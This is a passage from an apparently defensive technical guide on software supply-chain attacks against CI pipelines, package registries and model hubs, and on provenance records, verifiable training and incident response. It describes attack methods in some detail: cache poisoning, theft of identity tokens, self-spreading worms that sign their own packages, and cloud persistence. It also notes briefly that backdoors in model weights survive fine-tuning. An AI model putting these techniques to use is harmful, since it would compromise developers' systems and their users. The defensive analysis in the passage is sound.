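Accounts of the attack differ on how the first two versions were uploaded. Nesbitt writes that the workflow uploaded them with a stored token. PyPI's account is more reliable on this point because PyPI handled the uploads and could examine their attestations.

Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, said the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". According to Socket, William Woodruff, whose company Trail of Bits helped build PyPI's attestations, pointed out that the first two malicious versions had valid attestations. These correctly recorded that the project's workflow had published the versions, but neither the attestations nor their signatures could show that someone had tampered with the cache.

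An installer that required an attestation from the usual workflow would have blocked versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 but accepted 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. PyPI expected such attacks to become less effective once installers checked for the usual attestations. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that Google's deps.dev, a website about open-source packages, now displays attestations from PyPI and npm. PyPI also proposed identifying tokens that a project no longer uses after adopting trusted publishing, so maintainers can revoke them.

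The attack also led some users to suspect Ultralytics' models on Hugging Face, because scanners had flagged them. Schulz and colleagues concluded that the flags were false alarms triggered by the function `getattr`, which Qin and colleagues later found to be the cause of most "unsafe" labels. The malicious code was in the Python package, so scanning the model files could not have found it.

### Malicious packages with valid records in 2026

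In May 2026, attackers used a similar method on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May, they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The attack was part of Mini Shai-Hulud, a series of attacks in which a worm steals publishing credentials and uses them to infect more packages.

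The attackers began with a pwn request that poisoned a cache. When TanStack's release workflow restored the cache, the hostile code found the job's identity token in the runner's memory and used it to upload packages to npm, without waiting for the workflow's own publishing step. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) shows the record of one malicious version. The record correctly lists TanStack's repository, its release workflow, the main branch and a GitHub-hosted runner.

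Kurmi also found signs of tampering outside the record. The workflow's tests had failed, so GitHub had skipped the publishing step, yet the packages appeared on npm during the run. One package grew from 101 files and 0.9 megabytes in a clean version to 124 files and 3.2 megabytes in a malicious one. The malicious versions listed a new optional dependency, whose address pointed to an impostor commit in the attacker's fork of TanStack's repository.

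That dependency ran a script when it was installed. npm version 12 blocks both parts of this method by disabling install scripts and dependencies fetched from Git by default, as GitHub announced in June. Users can still allow them, and malware can also run later, when a program loads the package.

The worm then spread to more than 170 packages. When it ran in a workflow with an identity token, it could obtain a Sigstore certificate and produce a valid record for the next package it infected. Kurmi calls it the first documented npm worm to do this. The Ultralytics attack had already produced a malicious release with a valid attestation, but the worm repeated the process automatically.

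Valid records also appeared in later attacks:

- On 1 June, attackers hijacked a pipeline and compromised 32 of Red Hat's npm packages, which came with valid SLSA attestations. Red Hat said the attack had not affected its official products, according to Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026).
- In August, Mini Shai-Hulud attackers published ten malicious versions of a code generator, all with valid provenance, as Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports.
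- In September, the security company CloudSEK linked a campaign called GHAPPIER to another npm package with a valid record, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*.

A valid record is therefore no evidence that a package is harmless. A scanner or reviewer that treats it as a sign of safety may not check a hijacked release closely enough.

### How SLSA's defenders answered

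Kurmi and several news reports described the TanStack records as Build L3. SLSA (2026) disputed this in its response to the attack. The record format is the same at L2 and L3, and npm's own provenance reaches only L2 because the service doesn't isolate builds from each other. The TanStack attack broke three of the requirements for L3: one run altered a cache that another run used, build steps could reach the signing identity, and one run influenced the environment of the next.

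An L3 build service would have stopped the poisoned cache from reaching the release, but that is little help to someone who installs npm packages and has no control over how their authors build them. The record also has no field for the level, so users have to know which builders meet the requirements.

On GitHub, a project can currently reach L3 by using a shared reusable workflow to build and sign its releases. Developers then can't change the signing steps by editing the project's own workflow file. However, the project now relies on whoever controls the shared workflow, and SLSA acknowledges that this moves trust without removing it.

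L3 would not have fixed the pwn request that let the attackers in, and they could have used the same flaw to steal a publishing password instead. L3 also doesn't protect against hostile code in the source or in a package that the build installs. The build service would isolate that build properly, compile the hostile code and produce an accurate record of the build.

SLSA defends best against attackers who don't control the real pipeline. An attacker who registers a lookalike package can't produce a record that ties it to the genuine repository. Neither can an attacker who steals only an upload token, as the later Ultralytics versions showed.

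The reply also suggests checks beyond the signature, such as raising an alarm when a package appears during a failed workflow run. That could have shortened the TanStack attack by hours, but an attacker could avoid this alarm by letting the run finish successfully. According to Nesbitt, the intruder in an April 2026 attack on the npm package `intercom-client` deleted the workflow run afterwards, so investigators could not rely on it.

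An independent party can also build the program separately, on machines that don't share the original project's cache. For this reason, Homebrew's separate build produced a clean program during the Trivy attack. If a build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same bytes, anyone can compare the two results and notice a difference. Comparing them doesn't help if the hostile code is in the source that both parties use.

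Few users can do all these checks for every dependency. SLSA therefore has a format for a single summary, which a trusted verifier signs after examining several records. Users then rely on that verifier's judgement.

### Why a training run is harder to record

A software build typically takes minutes on one machine, starting from a commit that reviewers can read. A record of how a model was built would have to cover the training code, the data, any base model, the settings and the machines, each of which causes difficulties.

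The training data may consist of billions of web pages, some of which have since changed or disappeared. Publishers often can't release a copy for legal or commercial reasons. They can publish a hash, but outsiders can check it only if they have the same data. Even a matching hash doesn't show whether the data contains poisoned documents like those Souly and colleagues used.

Training a large model can take weeks, while GitHub stops a job on its hosted runners after six hours. Engineers often restart a training run from a saved state after a hardware failure, and may change its settings or data during the run. A complete record has to include each restart and each change.

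Large training runs also use thousands of chips that exchange results at every step. Tampering on one machine can affect the rest, so a user would need assurance about all of them to trust the final weights.

Repeating a training run often gives slightly different weights. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Graphics chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs or chip types. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so tiny differences grow. An auditor who repeats the training and gets weights with a different hash can't tell from that alone whether anyone cheated.

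### Attempts at verifiable training

The simplest approach is to treat training as a software build. Google's open-source project *Model Transparency* demonstrated this in 2023 with workflows that trained small image classifiers on GitHub and produced SLSA records for them. The method adds negligible overhead, but it is subject to the runner's time limit and the weaknesses of the build service.

Some processors can give stronger evidence by running a program in a protected area and signing a statement about which program they loaded. In *Atlas* (2025), Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller combined this hardware with signed records and a public log, and tried a prototype on two example pipelines. Users must trust the chip's manufacturer and the protected program, and that program could still train a model on poisoned data.

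Other researchers have the trainer save evidence that someone else can check. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, this evidence consists of the model's state, saved at intervals, and the order of the data. A verifier repeats a few of the steps and accepts small differences in the result. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole run, but the saved states take up space. For a model the size of Qwen3.8-27B, 1,000 copies of the weights alone would need 56 terabytes. Later work, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang and colleagues, 2023), showed that attackers can exploit the tolerance for small differences to pass the check dishonestly.

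Srivastava, Arora and Boneh removed the need for this tolerance in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). Their method calculates with extra precision, rounds the results in a controlled way and shares some of the rounding decisions with the auditor. They reproduced training exactly across three types of NVIDIA chip. The largest model they tested was GPT-2, with 117 million weights, about 240 times smaller than Qwen3.8-27B. The check takes at least as much computing as a second training run, because the auditor has to repeat the training.

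A cryptographic proof spares the verifier that work. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues built a system for proving that a trainer followed the stated procedure on a fixed dataset, without revealing the data or the weights. Checking a proof took 130 milliseconds. For a model with 10 million weights, producing one took 15 minutes per training step of 16 examples. At that rate, proving a single pass through 50,000 images (3,125 steps) would take nearly 33 days.

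All these methods can show that a trainer followed a certain procedure on certain data, but not that the data is free of backdoors.

### Recording the company's own training

Build records are more practical for the short steps that many companies carry out themselves. Suppose the invented company fine-tunes `parcel-lab/damage-classifier` on its own photographs, which takes a few hours. GitHub's record would contain the source commit but not the base model or the photographs. The team can largely fix this by writing the base model's commit hash and a hash of the photographs into a settings file in the repository, and having the training script check both before it starts. Anyone with the record can then find the commit, read the settings file and see which inputs the script should have used.

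As with publishing a package, a separate job should sign the record, so that the training job needs no permission to request an identity token. If training runs on the company's own GPU server, the record is only as reliable as that server, because an intruder there could change the model without the record showing it.

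## Finding and repairing the damage after a compromise

When a team learns that one of its actions or models was hostile, it should first stop using that action or model. It disables the workflows that call the action, or takes the service that loads the model offline, and cancels any run in progress. It should not delete files yet, because they may be the only record of what happened. But it can revoke credentials immediately, since a thief can use a stolen token until it stops working.

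### When the exposure began and ended

A project is exposed from the time the artefact becomes malicious until the project's last machine stops using it. Public warnings usually cover only the start of this period. *actions-cool/issues-helper GitHub Action Compromised* (Sharma, 2026) lists 68 malicious commits from the May 2026 attack on two actions, 53 for `issues-helper` and 15 for `maintain-one-comment`. The commits are dated between 19:10 and 19:31 UTC on 18 May. Attackers can forge commit dates, so a team should start its search some hours before the published time.

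Checking the hashes is more exact than checking the times. A job's log records the commit that the runner downloaded for each action, and if that commit is on Sharma's list, the job fetched the malicious code. A search by date alone can miss a run that started before the attack and was re-run during it, because GitHub lists the run under its original date.

For a model, the exposure window starts with the first malicious commit in the model repository. A service that loads the newest version may have downloaded that commit at any restart since then, while a pinned service is exposed only if it is pinned to a malicious commit.

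### Two actions that came back in September 2026

An exposure window can also reopen. GitHub disabled `issues-helper` and `maintain-one-comment` on 19 May, the day after the attack, and jobs that called them failed during setup. Nobody had repaired the tags, so when both repositories became available again on 16 September, workflows that referred to those tags resumed running the credential-stealing code without any new action by the attackers. Zanki (2026) made the problem public on 24 September in *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud*, written for the security company Socket.

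*Отключённые GitHub Actions ожили с вредоносными тегами и снова начали красть секреты* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on Socket's findings, says that about 15,000 repositories depend on `issues-helper`. Socket did not establish how many of them used tags, so 15,000 is the number of projects that could have been exposed through that action, not the number of confirmed victims. Many such workflows run every day or whenever someone opens an issue. GitHub had disabled the actions' repositories again by 25 September, so a daily workflow would have run the hostile code up to nine times.

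Socket could not find out why the repositories had returned, or whether their owners had asked for them to be restored. Projects that had left calls to the actions in their workflows in May were relying on GitHub's block without knowing it. Socket advises removing both actions or pinning them to a verified commit from before 18 May. Any project that ran them by tag after 16 September should replace every secret those jobs could access and look for unexpected commits.

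### Where the evidence is and how long it lasts

Some of the evidence disappears within days, so the team should copy it to storage that the affected accounts can't access. The retention periods below are the usual defaults, and some depend on the project's settings or plan.

| What the team wants to know | Where to look | How long the evidence lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Which commit of an action ran | Job logs on GitHub | 90 days |
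| Which package versions a job or machine installed | Lockfile history, job logs, installed packages | Lockfile history stays in Git; job logs last 90 days |
| Which version of a model a machine downloaded | Hugging Face's cache folder on that machine | Until someone deletes it; on a GitHub-hosted runner, until the job ends |
| Which files passed between workflow runs | The repository's list of Actions caches | Seven days after the last use, or less if space runs out |
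| Who changed settings or deleted a run | The organisation's audit log | 180 days, but only seven for Git events such as pushes |
| What someone did with a stolen AWS key | AWS's event history | 90 days |

On a machine that loaded the invented company's model, the downloaded version would normally be in this folder, named after its commit:

```text
~/.cache/huggingface/hub/models--parcel-lab--damage-classifier/snapshots/3f9c.../
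```

The team has to search for this folder on servers, developers' laptops and the company's own runners. It also has to check container images, shared drives and the private mirror, because a copy there may have a different path. Before deleting anything, the team should record the file hashes and keep one copy on an isolated machine. If the hub removes the model, that copy may be the only one the team can examine.

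Investigators should also check what else the compromised account did. In September 2025, GitGuardian investigated a malicious commit to FastUUID, a Python package that LiteLLM uses. The attacker had done nothing with the package for three days. GitGuardian then found that the same account had pushed identical commits to at least five other public repositories and an estimated ten private ones.

### The wfx campaign of November 2026

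On 10 November 2026, an attacker began using stolen credentials to add a secret-stealing script called wfx to GitHub repositories. The attacker first opened a pull request titled "docs: dependency audit notes" to test whether an account could write to the repository. If the account had enough access, the attacker pushed the script, which was about 1,500 lines long, usually into an existing workflow. The script collected the secrets and cloud credentials that the workflow could access. The attacker then reverted the change and deleted the workflow run and its logs, usually within a minute, according to StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom*.

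Published figures for the campaign range from under 2,000 to more than 60,000 because they count different things:

| What the researchers counted | Number | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked accounts | 4,837 | Aikido |
| Repositories that received a test pull request | 61,764 | Aikido |
| Repositories that received malicious commits | 8,093 | SafeDep |
| Repositories where the script ran | At least 1,806, later 1,835 | Aikido |

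The first figure for runs and SafeDep's count come from The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026), and the later figure comes from TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) says that the attacker pushed the script into tens of thousands of repositories, but that number fits only the test pull requests. The script ran in about 3% of the repositories that received a test pull request. The true totals are probably higher, because the researchers could see only public repositories and SafeDep searched only their default branches.

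Reverting a commit doesn't remove it from a repository's history, so researchers could search GitHub for the attacker's pull request title and commit messages. To find out whether the script had run, they looked at run numbers. GitHub numbers the runs of each workflow in order and doesn't reuse the number of a deleted run. If a workflow's history jumps from run 412 to run 414 just after the attacker's commit, run 413 probably executed the script. Maintainers also delete runs, so a gap elsewhere is weak evidence that the script ran. If the attacker added a new workflow and deleted its only run, there may be no other runs to show that one is missing.

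Other traces were less reliable. The script could leave files labelled `wfx-loot` or special cache entries, but repositories without them had also lost data. From about 05:30 UTC on 12 November, new copies of the script sent the stolen data to a Telegram chat instead of the attacker's servers, so blocking the published server addresses no longer stopped the theft. StepSecurity also found the script inside ordinary shell scripts that workflows already ran, where a search of the workflow files would not find it.

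The GhostAction campaign in October used the same general method as wfx. According to The Hacker News' *GhostAction Compromises About 1,900 GitHub Accounts, Targets Over 30,000 Repositories* (2026), its attackers tried to extract 3,174 secrets. Accounts hit by GhostAction were more likely to be hit by wfx, and in more than 100 repositories the wfx attacker put the script into GhostAction's workflow files. In *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories*, Aikido, the security company behind most of the counts, nevertheless considers the two campaigns probably the work of different actors, as Zorz reports. The overlap shows that many owners had not removed GhostAction's files a month later, and some may not have revoked the stolen credentials either.

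### Revoking credentials completely

Creating a new credential doesn't help if the old one still works. Trivy's maintainers replaced their credentials over several days, and an attacker with a token that was still valid may have stolen the new ones. Before giving new credentials to its workflows, a team should therefore use a clean machine to revoke every exposed credential, and should remove any access the attacker has added.

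A hijacked GitHub account can have several kinds of credential, and revoking one leaves the others valid. The Hacker News reports that SafeDep advises revoking the account's access tokens, SSH keys, login sessions and the OAuth grants that let outside applications act for the user. The owner should then turn on two-factor authentication and replace every secret the affected repositories can read.

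Outside applications matter because an attacker can use tokens issued to them, as happened in the wfx attack. StepSecurity traced 173 of the test pull requests, from 19 accounts, to tokens that GitHub had issued to the app of Fly.io, a hosting company. Deleting a personal access token would not have stopped the attacker from using these app tokens. StepSecurity found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io and does not know how the attacker got the tokens.

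Attackers can also use a stolen credential to create access that doesn't depend on it. According to Zorz, the wfx script did this in three ways:

- It created new long-lived access keys on AWS, Amazon's cloud service.
- It changed the trust policy of an AWS role, a set of permissions that approved users can take on, so that any AWS account could use the role.
- It added federated credentials to applications on Microsoft's Azure, so that workflows in the compromised repository could log in without a stored password.

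Replacing the stolen secrets doesn't undo any changes the attacker made to users, keys, roles or federated credentials. The team has to check these in every cloud account the workflow could reach against a list of what should be there.

The project may also need to revoke credentials it no longer uses. Poireault (2026) reports in *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* that the October version of GhostAction searched each repository's complete Git history. A password that a developer committed by mistake and later deleted is still in that history, and it may still work.

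GitHub has made it faster to revoke its credentials after a compromise. Since June 2026, companies on its enterprise plan have been able to revoke all of a user's GitHub credentials at once. Anyone who finds leaked GitHub tokens can also report them through an API that revokes them. The API originally covered personal access tokens, and in March GitHub added the tokens of outside applications. Neither tool can revoke a PyPI password or undo a change on AWS.

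### Clearing caches and rebuilding releases

Hostile files can return from a cache after the team has removed their source. The team should delete all of the repository's Actions caches, since an attacker could have saved files under any key, and clear the npm and pip caches on its own machines. The runner deletes its copies of actions before each job, but hostile code may have installed something elsewhere on a company's own runner, so reinstalling that machine is safer than searching it.

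Hugging Face's libraries keep a model's custom Python code in a separate folder, normally `~/.cache/huggingface/modules`. Deleting the downloaded weights leaves that code in place.

Every release that came from an exposed run, or that later used a cache from one, is suspect, even if its source code is clean and its signature and build record are valid. The team should rebuild from a reviewed commit on a fresh machine without caches, and publish the result under a new version number. On PyPI, yanking a release makes pip skip it during ordinary installs, but projects pinned to that exact version still get it, so the maintainer should delete a malicious release instead. Withdrawing a release doesn't remove it from users' machines, so the maintainer should also tell users its version number and hash.

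The team should also check for releases it didn't intend to make. In the wfx campaign, the attacker's commits triggered automatic publishing in a few projects. Zorz reports that one PHP package and two versions of a Go module were published with the script inside. The PHP package could infect a machine that installed it. In the Go module, the script was only in a workflow file, which Go never runs when it builds a program.

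If hostile code could read a signing key, users have to stop trusting that key. The team then creates a new key, checks the artefacts it wants to keep and signs them again.

### Copies of a hostile model

When a publisher or hub deletes a model, new downloads from that repository stop. Copies in local caches, private mirrors and container images keep working, and so do copies that other people have uploaded under different names. A server that has already loaded the model keeps it in memory until the program restarts.

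The repair depends on what was wrong with the model. If a pickle file or custom code ran malicious commands while the model was loading, the team treats that machine like an exposed runner and revokes every credential it held. A fine-tuned copy saved as safetensors doesn't contain that code, but the machine used for the fine-tuning loaded the original.

A backdoor in the weights may leave the machine and its credentials unharmed, but quantized and fine-tuned versions of the model can inherit it, since further training doesn't reliably remove it. The team should replace those versions too, rebuilding them from a trusted base model. It can find some of them through its own inventory and, for public models, the `base_model` field on the hub.

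The company also has to review a backdoored model's decisions. If its photo classifier approved refunds during the exposure window, staff can check a sample of those photographs, starting with the most expensive items. Any photographs the model labelled for later training need the same check, or the next model may learn the same mistakes.

### A timeline for the invented company

Suppose the company still supports an older version of its service from the branch `release/1.x`. The workflow there has no lockfile, runs on GitHub's machines and packs the damage classifier into each container image. It publishes with a stored token that only the release job receives. Attackers take over one of the actions it calls by tag:

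| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 08:30 | The company publishes release 1.8.2 |
| Tuesday 09:00 | Attackers move the action's tag to hostile code |
| Tuesday 10:20 | A test run calls the action, downloads the model and saves it in the Actions cache |
| Tuesday 13:40 | A release run calls the action and publishes 1.8.3 with the stored token |
| Tuesday 15:00 | The action's maintainers repair the tag |
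| Tuesday 16:30 | A release run calls the repaired action, restores the cached model and publishes 1.8.4 |
| Wednesday 09:00 | The team reads about the attack and stops its workflows |
| Wednesday 09:30 | The team revokes the publishing token |

The tag pointed to malicious code for six hours, and two workflow runs took place in that time. But the attackers could have used the publishing token for almost 20 hours, from 13:40 on Tuesday until 09:30 on Wednesday.

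| Item | Can the team still trust it? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing token | No; the second exposed run held it | Revokes it and checks every upload since 13:40 on Tuesday |
| GitHub tokens of the two exposed jobs | They expired when the jobs ended | Checks for commits or releases made while the jobs ran |
| Cached model | No; hostile code could have changed it before the job saved it | Records its hash, then deletes all the caches |
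| Release 1.8.2 | Only if its digest matches the one recorded before 09:00 on Tuesday | Compares the digests, since a thief with the token could have replaced the image under the same tag |
| Release 1.8.3 | No; an exposed run built it | Withdraws and replaces it |
| Release 1.8.4 | No; it contains the cached model | Withdraws and replaces it |

Release 1.8.4 would be easy to miss because its run started after the maintainers had repaired the tag and its log shows only clean actions. If the model in the 1.8.4 image has the same hash as the one in the company's inventory, the attackers didn't change the weights. The team would still have to check everything else the run restored from the cache, so rebuilding is simpler.

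The team pins the action to a clean commit on `release/1.x` and takes the model from its private mirror, which neither exposed job could write to. It builds release 1.8.5 without a cache, publishes it with a short-lived credential, and tells customers to replace both 1.8.3 and 1.8.4.
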